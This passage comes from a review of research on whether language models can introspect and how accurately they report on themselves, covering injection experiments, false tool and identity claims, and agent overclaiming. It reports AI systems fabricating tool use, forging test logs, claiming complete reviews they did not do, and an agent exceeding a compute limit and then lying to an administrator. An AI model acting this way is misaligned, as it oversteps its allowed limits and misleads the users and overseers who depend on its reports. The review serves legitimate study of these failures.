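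The lack of false alarms depended on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, it answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. It hinted at the injected concept in only 2 of its 50 responses to an injection. Users asking a model about its internal state are more likely to ask an open question like this than to describe the experiment first.

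An injected concept could still affect what the model wrote when the model failed to report it. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's test doesn't show what the models detect. In each trial, the test either alters a model's activations or leaves them alone, so a model that detects only that something is odd would do as well as one that detects a change to its activations.

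Claude's activations aren't open to outsiders, so Singh and colleagues used five models with public weights. They added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight", where the prompt begins with about 20 lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and they leave the activations unchanged. Four of the five models often mistook the strange prompt for an injection, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced Claude's pattern most clearly. The other three models reported an injection at the following rates.

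| Model | No intervention | Injection | Strange prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when it got only a strange prompt as when it got a real injection. In this version of the test, however, the models could answer only "injected" or "not injected", and a model that has just read 20 lines about sushi has some reason to answer that somebody injected a thought.

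A fairer version of the test offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, and the models still did badly. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of injections and attributed another 38% to prompt manipulation. It recognised only 28% of the strange prompts and answered that nothing had happened for 55% of them. The model may have detected some injections, since it answered "injection" less often for strange prompts (17%) than for real injections. But the injection might also have pushed the model towards that answer without the model detecting anything.

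The layer of injection also limits how far the result applies to Claude. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best. In their main experiments it was never later than layer 8, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was layer 2 of 80. Opus 4.1 detected injections best about two thirds of the way through its network. An injection at layer 2 is almost a change to the input, so it isn't surprising that Llama mistook it for one. The open models may have been detecting something different from what Claude detected.

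Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's test can't establish that models introspect, though they don't conclude that models can't. They think even success in their own version of the test wouldn't be enough. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could detect many injections. Its reports would be accurate, but it wouldn't need to represent the activations as the system's own states.

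In September, Zou, Sun and colleagues replied to this critique in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They reject the contrast between introspection and detecting an anomaly. They count detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the anomaly is inside the network and the report depends on it without simply translating it into words. This settles part of the dispute by definition, but their experiments also add new evidence.

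In one experiment, researchers showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". The researchers read the answer from the probabilities for the first token, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Injections correctly located | False alarms without an injection |
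|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words. They overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The false-alarm rates also varied widely. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

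Replacing one of the ten words with the concept's name didn't reproduce the effect. This rebuts a simple form of the objection, that the models respond to any oddity in the text, but it doesn't address the gaslight result, because one odd word in a list is a much weaker cue than 20 lines of instructions to be obsessed.

More importantly, Zou and colleagues found attention heads that help produce the report. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Zou and colleagues found 32 in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, that influence whether the model reports an injection at all. They call these gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position.

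To separate the two roles, the researchers copied the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads' output still indicated a location. So a model can report no injection while part of its network carries information about where one occurred.

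This also helps to explain why models notice some concepts and miss others. A head's attention to a position depends on how well the position's key (a list of numbers describing what is there) matches the head's query (a list describing what the head is looking for). If an injection changes the key by $\Delta K$ and the query $q$ stays the same, the attention score changes by

$$\Delta s = \frac{|\Delta K|\,|q|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

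where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the query, and $d$ is the length of each list. A large change at right angles to the query has no effect on the score. In the gate heads, the main part of the key change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for easily located concepts as for hard ones, but its match with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. Whether the model reported a concept therefore depended more on how the heads read the change than on its size.

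### States that nobody tampered with

Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary use, where models don't have concepts injected into them. Reports about states that researchers haven't altered are harder to test, because a model can often infer such a state from the text that produced it.

Ji-An and colleagues had models predict labels based on the models' own activations. The models read short descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". Each description's label, 0 or 1, depended on where the model's activations fell along some direction. After seeing labelled examples, the models could label new descriptions, which looked like knowledge of their own activations.

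Singh and colleagues showed that this task doesn't require such knowledge. They trained simple classifiers on the numerical codes for the input words, before the network processed them, and these matched or beat the models' predictions. When they used a direction unrelated to right and wrong, fitted to randomly shuffled labels, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. This result is weaker evidence, because a model might have access to its meaningful states but not to an arbitrary direction.

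They also examined a test in which models predicted how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. The comparison was uneven, since each classifier learned from about 450 examples and the models from 30, but it still shows that much of the answer could be predicted from the names alone.

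Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed such clues from a related test, which asks whether models can control their activations. Four models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received an unexplained score based on how positive, morally acceptable or true its activations made the sentence appear. It had to raise the score without changing a word. On film-review sentences, the measured positivity rose about as much with random scores as with real ones. Across all the settings, the effects were small and inconsistent. The models may have failed because they couldn't learn from scores alone, so the results are stronger evidence that models can't easily control their activations than that they have no access to them.

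The dispute over temperature concerns the same issue. Gemini judged its temperature by reading its own sentence, which Comșa and Shanahan counted as introspection but which would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. Temperature is applied to the network's output probabilities, so the network never receives the temperature value. It could still have an advantage over an outsider if it detected words in its transcript that it would itself have rated as unlikely.

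Song and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage. Three of their four models even reported a high temperature more often for sentences about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than for sentences about elephants. The models' accuracy was no better than chance, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because two thirds of the sentences came from the factual and "crazy" prompts, where the models gave almost automatic answers that were right half the time. Even perfect judgement on the remaining third would have raised their accuracy to only 67%. The comparison with other models is more informative because those models faced the same difficulty.

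An earlier study by Song, Hu and Mahowald, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used an internal quantity that researchers can measure exactly. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they calculated how strongly a model preferred the first:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability the model gives to the sentence $S$. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly its answer favoured one over the other. They did this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Agreement between the two measures was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

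If models could consult their own probabilities, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start, but they didn't. The result is weak evidence about fabrication, however, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about the world, and a model that answers it from what it has learned about grammar isn't misreporting anything. For the models with at least 70 billion parameters, the answers were more accurate than judgments based on their probabilities, so matching those probabilities more closely could have made the answers worse.

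An October 2026 study by Atkinson and colleagues, which looked inside models that had learned random preferences, offers more favourable evidence. Early in training, the preferences revealed by Qwen3 32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with those intended for its fictional characters, but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

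They then built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same new character. The model that started from the early version of Qwen reported unfaithfully, and the one that started from the later version reported faithfully. They compared the weights that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 means an identical pattern.

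In the faithful models, layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the unfaithful ones, it mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the unfaithful models stored the preferences in layers too late for the reporting process to use them. A further experiment supports this. Qwen3 14B didn't learn to report faithfully when training could change all 40 of its layers, but its reports improved markedly when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Claude's arithmetic may be similar, with one process producing the answer and another the explanation.

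The scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlap too much to classify any one model by its score. Every faithful model in the 32 pairs also started from the later version of Qwen, so the difference in scores may partly reflect longer training. A faithful model with a low score might also give reports that are true but not grounded.

### Invented detail around a real signal

Even a successful detection in Lindsey's experiments supports only part of what the model wrote. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 correctly named the concept, then added that it sensed Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment confirms that the concept was injected, but provides no evidence that anything appeared vividly.

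A model can also be right that something happened but invent what it was. When Lindsey injected random directions into Opus 4.1 at higher strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. The thoughts it named in this and a related test included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the names were made up even if the detections were real. Singh and colleagues describe similar work by Lederman and Mahowald, in which models that detected an injection often gave common words when they had to name it. A variant of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests reported thoughts even when nothing had been injected, most often of an apple or an elephant.

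Lindsey asked models what word came to mind as they read a sentence, but replaced the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the forced answer, didn't have this effect. The model was therefore using internal information, something like a record of what it had been about to say. But when it accepted the word, it also made up an explanation of why "bread" had come to mind.

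A check on a self-report therefore has to test each claim separately, since a correct detection doesn't show that the description or the reason that follows it is correct. The model's own expressions of doubt may not help either. In two of the examples that Lindsey prints, Opus 4.1 correctly sensed an injection of "poetry" or "secrecy" and then wondered whether the injection was real, which was the part the experiment could confirm. It expressed no such doubt about Orion and the Big Dipper. A few selected responses can't show how often the model doubts the wrong claim.

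## False claims about identity, tools and past actions in deployed systems

Researchers had to trace Claude's activations to show that its claim to have carried the 1 in an addition problem was false. Claims about a model's name, tools or past actions are much easier to check, because the developer's records or the action log usually contain the answer.

### A laptop that didn't exist

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes tests in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had no tool for running code. In 71 transcripts, the model still claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

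o3 also defended false claims about its past actions when users questioned them. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave one and claimed it had used a program to generate and test it. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that there had been no program.

Transluce generated more than a thousand conversations, some with human testers and others with AI agents that played the user. Dividing 71 by that total wouldn't give a rate for ordinary use, because these users were looking for false claims by asking for things that call for code and pressing the model on its answers. The released version of o3 also came with a Python tool, according to OpenAI's system card, so its users could often get a real computation. The count does show that the laptop claim wasn't a single odd response.

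The system card also describes a false report with a more obvious motive. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an agent an urgent job and a limit of 100 compute credits, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent answered that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue its goal, so this case can't show how often such false reports happen either. But it comes closer to lying than the laptop case does, because the agent had changed the limit itself and its answer hid that it had broken a rule.

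### Claims to have used missing tools

Models made similar claims in ordinary use well before o3, and Anthropic now reports in its system cards how often its models claim to use tools they lack. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. According to the service's public settings, the models had no web access, no way to run code and no memory of earlier sessions, so any claim to have used one of these was false.

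O'Brien and colleagues used language models to pick out candidate conversations from 11,429 that involved Python code, then read the candidates. In 450 of them, the user seemed to expect an ability that the assistant lacked. They then searched for explicit refusals, such as "I cannot". The table shows the four most common expectations.

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | With an explicit refusal |
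|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |
| All 450, including rarer expectations | 450 | 30.7% |

In some of the conversations without a refusal, the model fabricated nothing and instead added a caveat, wrote a script for the user to run, or did a simple sum correctly without a tool. O'Brien and colleagues didn't count the fabrications, but they give many examples. One user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the model said it had set one for 2pm. Another user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The model wrote a Python script and displayed its supposed output, which included two numbers that weren't on the list.

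Refusals were most common for images, which a text-only assistant can hardly fake. The selection of conversations could account for some of this, because O'Brien and colleagues left out conversations in which users seemed happy to receive a Python script instead of a picture, and these would rarely have contained a refusal. But they applied the same rule to calculations and running code, where refusals were much rarer, so it is plausible that the models refused less often when text could pass for the result.

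Users may also find it harder to learn from a fabrication than from a refusal. Of the users who expected web access, 18% expected it in more than one conversation, while nobody repeated a request for an image. However, users who were refused may have stopped using the service.

### Names, developers and cutoff dates

A model can reliably state its own name only if it learned the name in training or the operator put it in the prompt, because it can't look the name up in its own network. Its training text also often mentions ChatGPT and Claude, so a model with little training on its own identity may wrongly give one of those names.

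*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 12 indirect prompts about their name, developer or developer's country. One prompt describes a future museum exhibit about the model and asks how the sentence "This creation was developed by" would continue. Each prompt started ten conversations. If the model evaded the question, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. A judge model then decided whether the tested model had given the right identity, stated a wrong one directly, given a wrong one with hedging or in a role-play, or given none.

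The share of conversations with a direct false claim, the closest of these measures to fabrication, ranged from 0% to 82% across models. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74% and Step-3.5-Flash at 66%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. Models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These figures don't predict how a model will respond when someone plainly asks its name, which Krishna and Jain expect models to handle adequately. Some of the prompts strongly push the model to guess. In one, the user plays a film detective and asks which organisation the detective would dramatically accuse. Another is closer to an ordinary question: the user has forgotten which model this is and needs to find the right website to manage a subscription, so a false answer could send them to the wrong company. Krishna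 and Jain also checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it was inconsistent in classifying false claims as direct or hedged.

Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs and may pass on its identity along with its skills. Chatbot conversations copied onto the web could have the same effect, and the test can't distinguish the two. The rate was much lower in newer versions, falling from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Developers can probably correct this kind of self-report with fairly simple training, since there are only a few facts to learn.

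*STEMMA* doesn't test claims about training data or knowledge cutoffs. A cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends, and a model has to learn it much as it learns its name. People keep writing about events for years afterwards, so the training text has relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. A model that judged its cutoff by how much it remembered would tend to guess too early. For the same reason, the developer's official date can overstate how recent the model's knowledge is.

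WildChat offers little evidence on this point. In six conversations, users asked for code that worked with the latest version of some library. The model mentioned its training cutoff in three of them. It gave no warning in the other three, and two of those users then had trouble with the code. Claims about particular training documents are harder to check, because developers rarely publish a full list of what they trained on.

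### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent can spend an hour on a task and then summarise it in a paragraph, which may be all the user reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such summaries with records of the agents' actions. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts included a request to report how the agent had scoped the review, and all the files for a task fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

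Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a tool returned even one line found in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared the final report with the list of untouched files. The table gives the results for five of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Of those: claimed a complete review | Of those: didn't mention the gap | Of those: admitted the gap |
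|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Only explicit claims that the review was complete are fabrications, and they occurred in 36% of all runs. Grok-4.6 made the fewest, but it did not mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews, even though the prompt had asked about the scope. It would look the most honest of the twelve models if they were ranked by fabrications alone, but Claude Opus 5 admitted gaps more often.

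Many of the false claims involved more than one unread file. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but they had warned their users that the review was incomplete.

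In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, which reported back to the main agent. More reviews then covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model. Main agents may have been passing on subagents' false claims, but that can't fully explain the result, because the GPT models did about as badly when they had to do all the work themselves.

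These rates apply to long and rather tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They designed the tasks by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude.

User complaints show that AI coding agents give false reports of their work outside tests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 public issue reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of these (15.7%), an agent made an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something. Agents forged evidence, such as a test log, in 53 (9.7%), and presented flawed or unchecked work as sound in 50 (9.1%). One failure can belong to several categories, so between 16% and 35% of the failures involved at least one of these problems.

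In one of the incidents, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code, but the model changed a configuration file. When the developer objected, the model wrote that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there.

The percentages are shares of reported failures, not of tasks. People don't report false claims they haven't noticed, and they rarely open an issue to say that an agent described its work correctly. The same limit applies to a larger study by Tang and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes in 20,574 coding sessions.

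Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. They also note that Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

### Why models invent actions

A model that claims to have run code on a laptop may be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, since a programmer who gave someone a computed number would probably have used a laptop. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes similar inventions in AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals together. One agent, o3, insisted that it had a phone and could call venues for an event. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote to the owner of a games channel that it had been following the channel "for years".

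Few people would believe that a chatbot owns a phone, so claims like these are a poor way to deceive anyone. That makes deliberate deception a less likely explanation and careless imitation a more likely one. The WildChat conversations are also evidence for imitation. In them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made up program output and visits to web pages before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the behaviour doesn't require long hidden reasoning or the training that produces it.

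In Transluce's tests, OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT-series models did. Imitation doesn't explain this difference, but reward could. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding attempts that a grader marks successful. If the grade depends only on the final answer, claiming to have run a check may be rewarded as much as running it, and takes much less work. The grader can reward a claim that no user would believe, so the absurdity of the laptop claim is weaker evidence against this explanation than it first seems.

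According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Its explanation deserves weight because it can inspect and change the training. The remedy's success is weaker evidence for the explanation, since rewarding honesty would presumably reduce false claims whatever their cause. The remedy also didn't solve the wider problem. When the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, left a review incomplete, they claimed to have completed it 48% of the time.

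A model's reasoning sometimes supports the reward explanation more directly. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini requests beyond its abilities, such as tracing every step of a program exactly to find its result. It claimed to have done the work, and they report that it frequently revealed an intention to deceive in its chain of thought. Tekofsky found no such statement from any of the 16 models that had run in AI Village, some of them for hundreds of hours. The models and tasks differed, so the two findings are compatible. A model can also leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought, as happened in many of the planted-hint tests.

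Transluce proposed lost reasoning as another cause. OpenAI's reasoning models could lose their chain of thought from one turn to the next. When a user asked o3 how it had found its prime number, the model had the number in its context but not the reasoning that had produced it. It had to either state that the method was unavailable or make one up. This is consistent with o3 defending its claims in later turns, but it can't explain a false claim in the first answer, when the reasoning was still available.

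Tekofsky suspects that something similar happens when an agent compresses its memory. When o3 got stuck creating a social media account, it made up a placeholder name and password. A compressed memory could easily keep the name but omit that it was invented. Tekofsky reports that o3 often invented data and then treated it as real, much more than the other agents did, but gives no counts.

Models also misreport information that is still available to them. In the review tasks, the agent's record showed which files it had opened, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1's notes recorded that a charity had rejected its benefits-screening tool, next to another agent's claim that the charity had validated it. The model then wrote in emails that the charity was deploying the tool globally. In the forum post *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain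 tool*, a developer describes a model that requested a web-crawling tool and then denied doing so, although the request had been logged. This is one person's account of one setup, but it is consistent with the other cases.

Lost reasoning therefore probably makes later explanations worse, but it is probably not the main source of false claims. Imitation and reward can combine, so that the detail of the laptop comes from human writing and training makes the model more likely to claim a result. Researchers could measure the effect of lost reasoning by asking the same follow-up question with and without the earlier chain of thought restored, and comparing how often the model answers that it never ran the code.

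## Studies that measure both kinds in the same model

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate studies that test errors about the world and errors about the self in different models, with different questions and scoring. To show that a model does worse on questions about itself, a study has to test the same model on both kinds of question.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 world questions and 100 self questions, and lets it abstain on any of them.

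| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World questions | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12 out of 20, or 60% |
| Self questions | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 out of 60, or 50% |

The model states more than twice as many falsehoods about itself as about the world, so its answers about itself would mislead a user more often. Its hallucination rate is still lower for questions about itself, because it is more likely to hold back when it doesn't have the right answer.

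Now suppose the model states 90% confidence in every answer. It is right on 80 of the 92 world questions it answers (87%) and on 40 of the 70 self questions (57%), so its confidence is about right on world questions but 33 points too high on self questions. Because the stated confidence never varies, it doesn't help a user pick out the wrong answers of either kind.

Some of the contrast could come from the difficulty of the questions. The world questions are easy for this model, so the few it misses may be ones where it strongly favors a wrong answer and wouldn't decline to respond. A harder set would include more questions that it can't answer. It might decline more of these, which would lower its hallucination rate without any change in the model.

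The evaluator could instead choose world questions so that the model also gets 40 right. Its abstentions and confidence would then be easier to compare, but the scores would no longer show whether the model knows less about itself, because the evaluator has made them equal. To find that out, the evaluator has to set difficulty by another standard, such as how often a second model answers the world questions correctly and how often it correctly predicts the first model's behaviour.

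The answer keys for the two kinds of question also have to be equally accurate. Researchers can look up a publication date in a library catalogue, but they can only estimate how a model behaves under pressure by running it repeatedly. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no, a random 10% of the answers in the key for the self questions are wrong, and the model answers 80% of each kind correctly. It would score 80% on the world questions but only $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, or 74%, on the self questions, and the six-point gap would come entirely from errors in the key.

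Finally, a fair comparison has to give the model the same permission to abstain, and use the same scoring, for questions about itself and questions about the world. AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's questions about behaviour accepted only a number, so any difference between their results would partly reflect the instructions. An explanation of several sentences also has more chances to be wrong than a single date, so an evaluator has to decide whether to score whole answers or individual claims.

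None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, an early benchmark that asks models about themselves. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls it comprehensive and notes that some of the abilities it tests overlap with self-awareness. But its questions are unrelated to those in factual benchmarks, so the difference between a model's scores on the two has no clear meaning. Ackerman's experiments come closer to a fair comparison because they use the same questions to test what a model knows and what it knows about itself.

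### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman used 447 hard science questions and 500 short factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a written-answer version. Models released between early 2024 and August 2025 first answered the questions normally, as a baseline, and then played two games with the same questions.

In the Delegate Game, a model can either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and it has to maximise the number the team gets right. It first sees 50 questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so it can judge how good the teammate is. Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right. If the model decides by tossing a coin, the team scores about 50. If it passes the teammate the 50 questions it would miss, the teammate gets about 25 of those right and the team scores about 75. The game therefore rewards a model for distinguishing the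 questions it would get right from those it would miss, without asking it to state its confidence.

Ackerman measured how strongly a model's choice to answer a question correlated with whether it had answered correctly at baseline, controlling for topic, length and other surface features of the question. Many models showed some relation, but across 17 models and four sets of questions the correlation never rose above about 0.3. Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman could instead use how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options. This predicted the choices better, with a correlation of almost 0.5 for the best model.

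Even the models with a usable signal mostly failed to benefit from it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Models often relied on misleading cues instead. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. OpenAI's models rarely delegated, even to a much stronger teammate. Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices when the prompt allowed it, but the explanations often contradicted one another, and Ackerman doubts that a real internal signal guided them.

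The Second Chance Game tests a different kind of self-knowledge. The model is shown a question from the baseline test with its earlier answer blanked out. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models also change some answers merely because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission" and the model simply had to choose again. If $c_{\text{game}}$ and $c_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of answers that changed in the two versions, the score is

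$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game has a lift of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, which is roughly the highest lift any model achieved.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, by picking an option it considers implausible or by making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for all three strategies. On the multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results in both subjects that none of the strategies could explain. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had ranked second at baseline.

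That pattern fits self-simulation, but it doesn't establish whether the knowledge is specific to the model itself. A model told that an answer was wrong could avoid whichever option seems most plausible, and it might do the same if the answer had come from someone else. Telling the model that another model gave the wrong answer would test this. If it still avoided the option it would most often choose itself, its success would show little about self-knowledge.

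The two games suggest that knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer are separate abilities, since the models that did well in one game weren't generally the ones that did well in the other. The results can't be used to rank world questions against self questions, because a correlation of 0.3 and a lift of 0.5 aren't on a common scale. Newer models tended to do better in both games, so today's models may well do better than those tested.

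### Confidence and reasons in one response

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* collected an answer about the world, a confidence rating and a set of reasons in a single response. The study used 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, and a document that gave a false answer to each. It tested six models, two of them with and without extended reasoning. In one condition, a model answered first and then saw the document. In another, the prompt included an instruction to rely on its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

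In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one of these conditions and rejected it in the other. The reasoning behind the opposite answers was almost the same. These pairs scored 0.784 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and an average of 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, the document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this once and rejected it once. Both times it said that Seki was an amateur astronomer, helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar.

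The method partly produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the reasons had little to do with the decision. Before comparing the texts, the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are where a model would state why it trusted one source over the other. Most of what remains is a list of facts about the subject, which ought to stay the same. The finding therefore shows that most of the text isn't a reason for the choice, but not that the reasons were false.

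The samples are also small. Of the 71 pairs, 3 came from DeepSeek-R1, 6 from Llama 4 Maverick and 12 from GPT-4o, which was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer.

Among the obscure questions, a model's confidence rating had no relation to how well known the subject was, but it correlated weakly with whether the model had known the answer before it saw the document ($r = 0.134$). This suggests that the models used information besides the subject's fame. However, the ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in what the models knew, so they are nearly useless for deciding whether to trust any one answer.

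Across all responses, GPT-4o's confidence correlated at −0.23 with its tendency to follow the document. In a third condition, however, the prompt told models to answer only from the document, so a high rating there expressed confidence in the document. Excluding that condition and the famous subjects strengthened the correlation to −0.73.

The same point weakens the study's criticism of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's correlation over all responses was close to zero, and the study concludes that its ratings vary with the instructions and only imitate calibration. But in the narrower set of responses, Claude's correlation was −0.59. The study attributes the near-zero correlation to the condition in which models had to rely on their own knowledge, yet the narrower set includes that condition. The conditions excluded from that set are more likely causes, especially the document-only prompts, where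 a model that follows the document with high confidence is doing what the user asked.

### Confidence that fits the explanation better than the answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found nearly the opposite, that a model's confidence didn't track whether its answer was right but did track how informative its explanation was. The study gave 18 models short profiles based on real datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence level. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a similar profile with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it.

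If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's results for each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Model's own answer was right | Predictions right without explanation | Predictions right with explanation | Normalised gain |
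|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
| Medium | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
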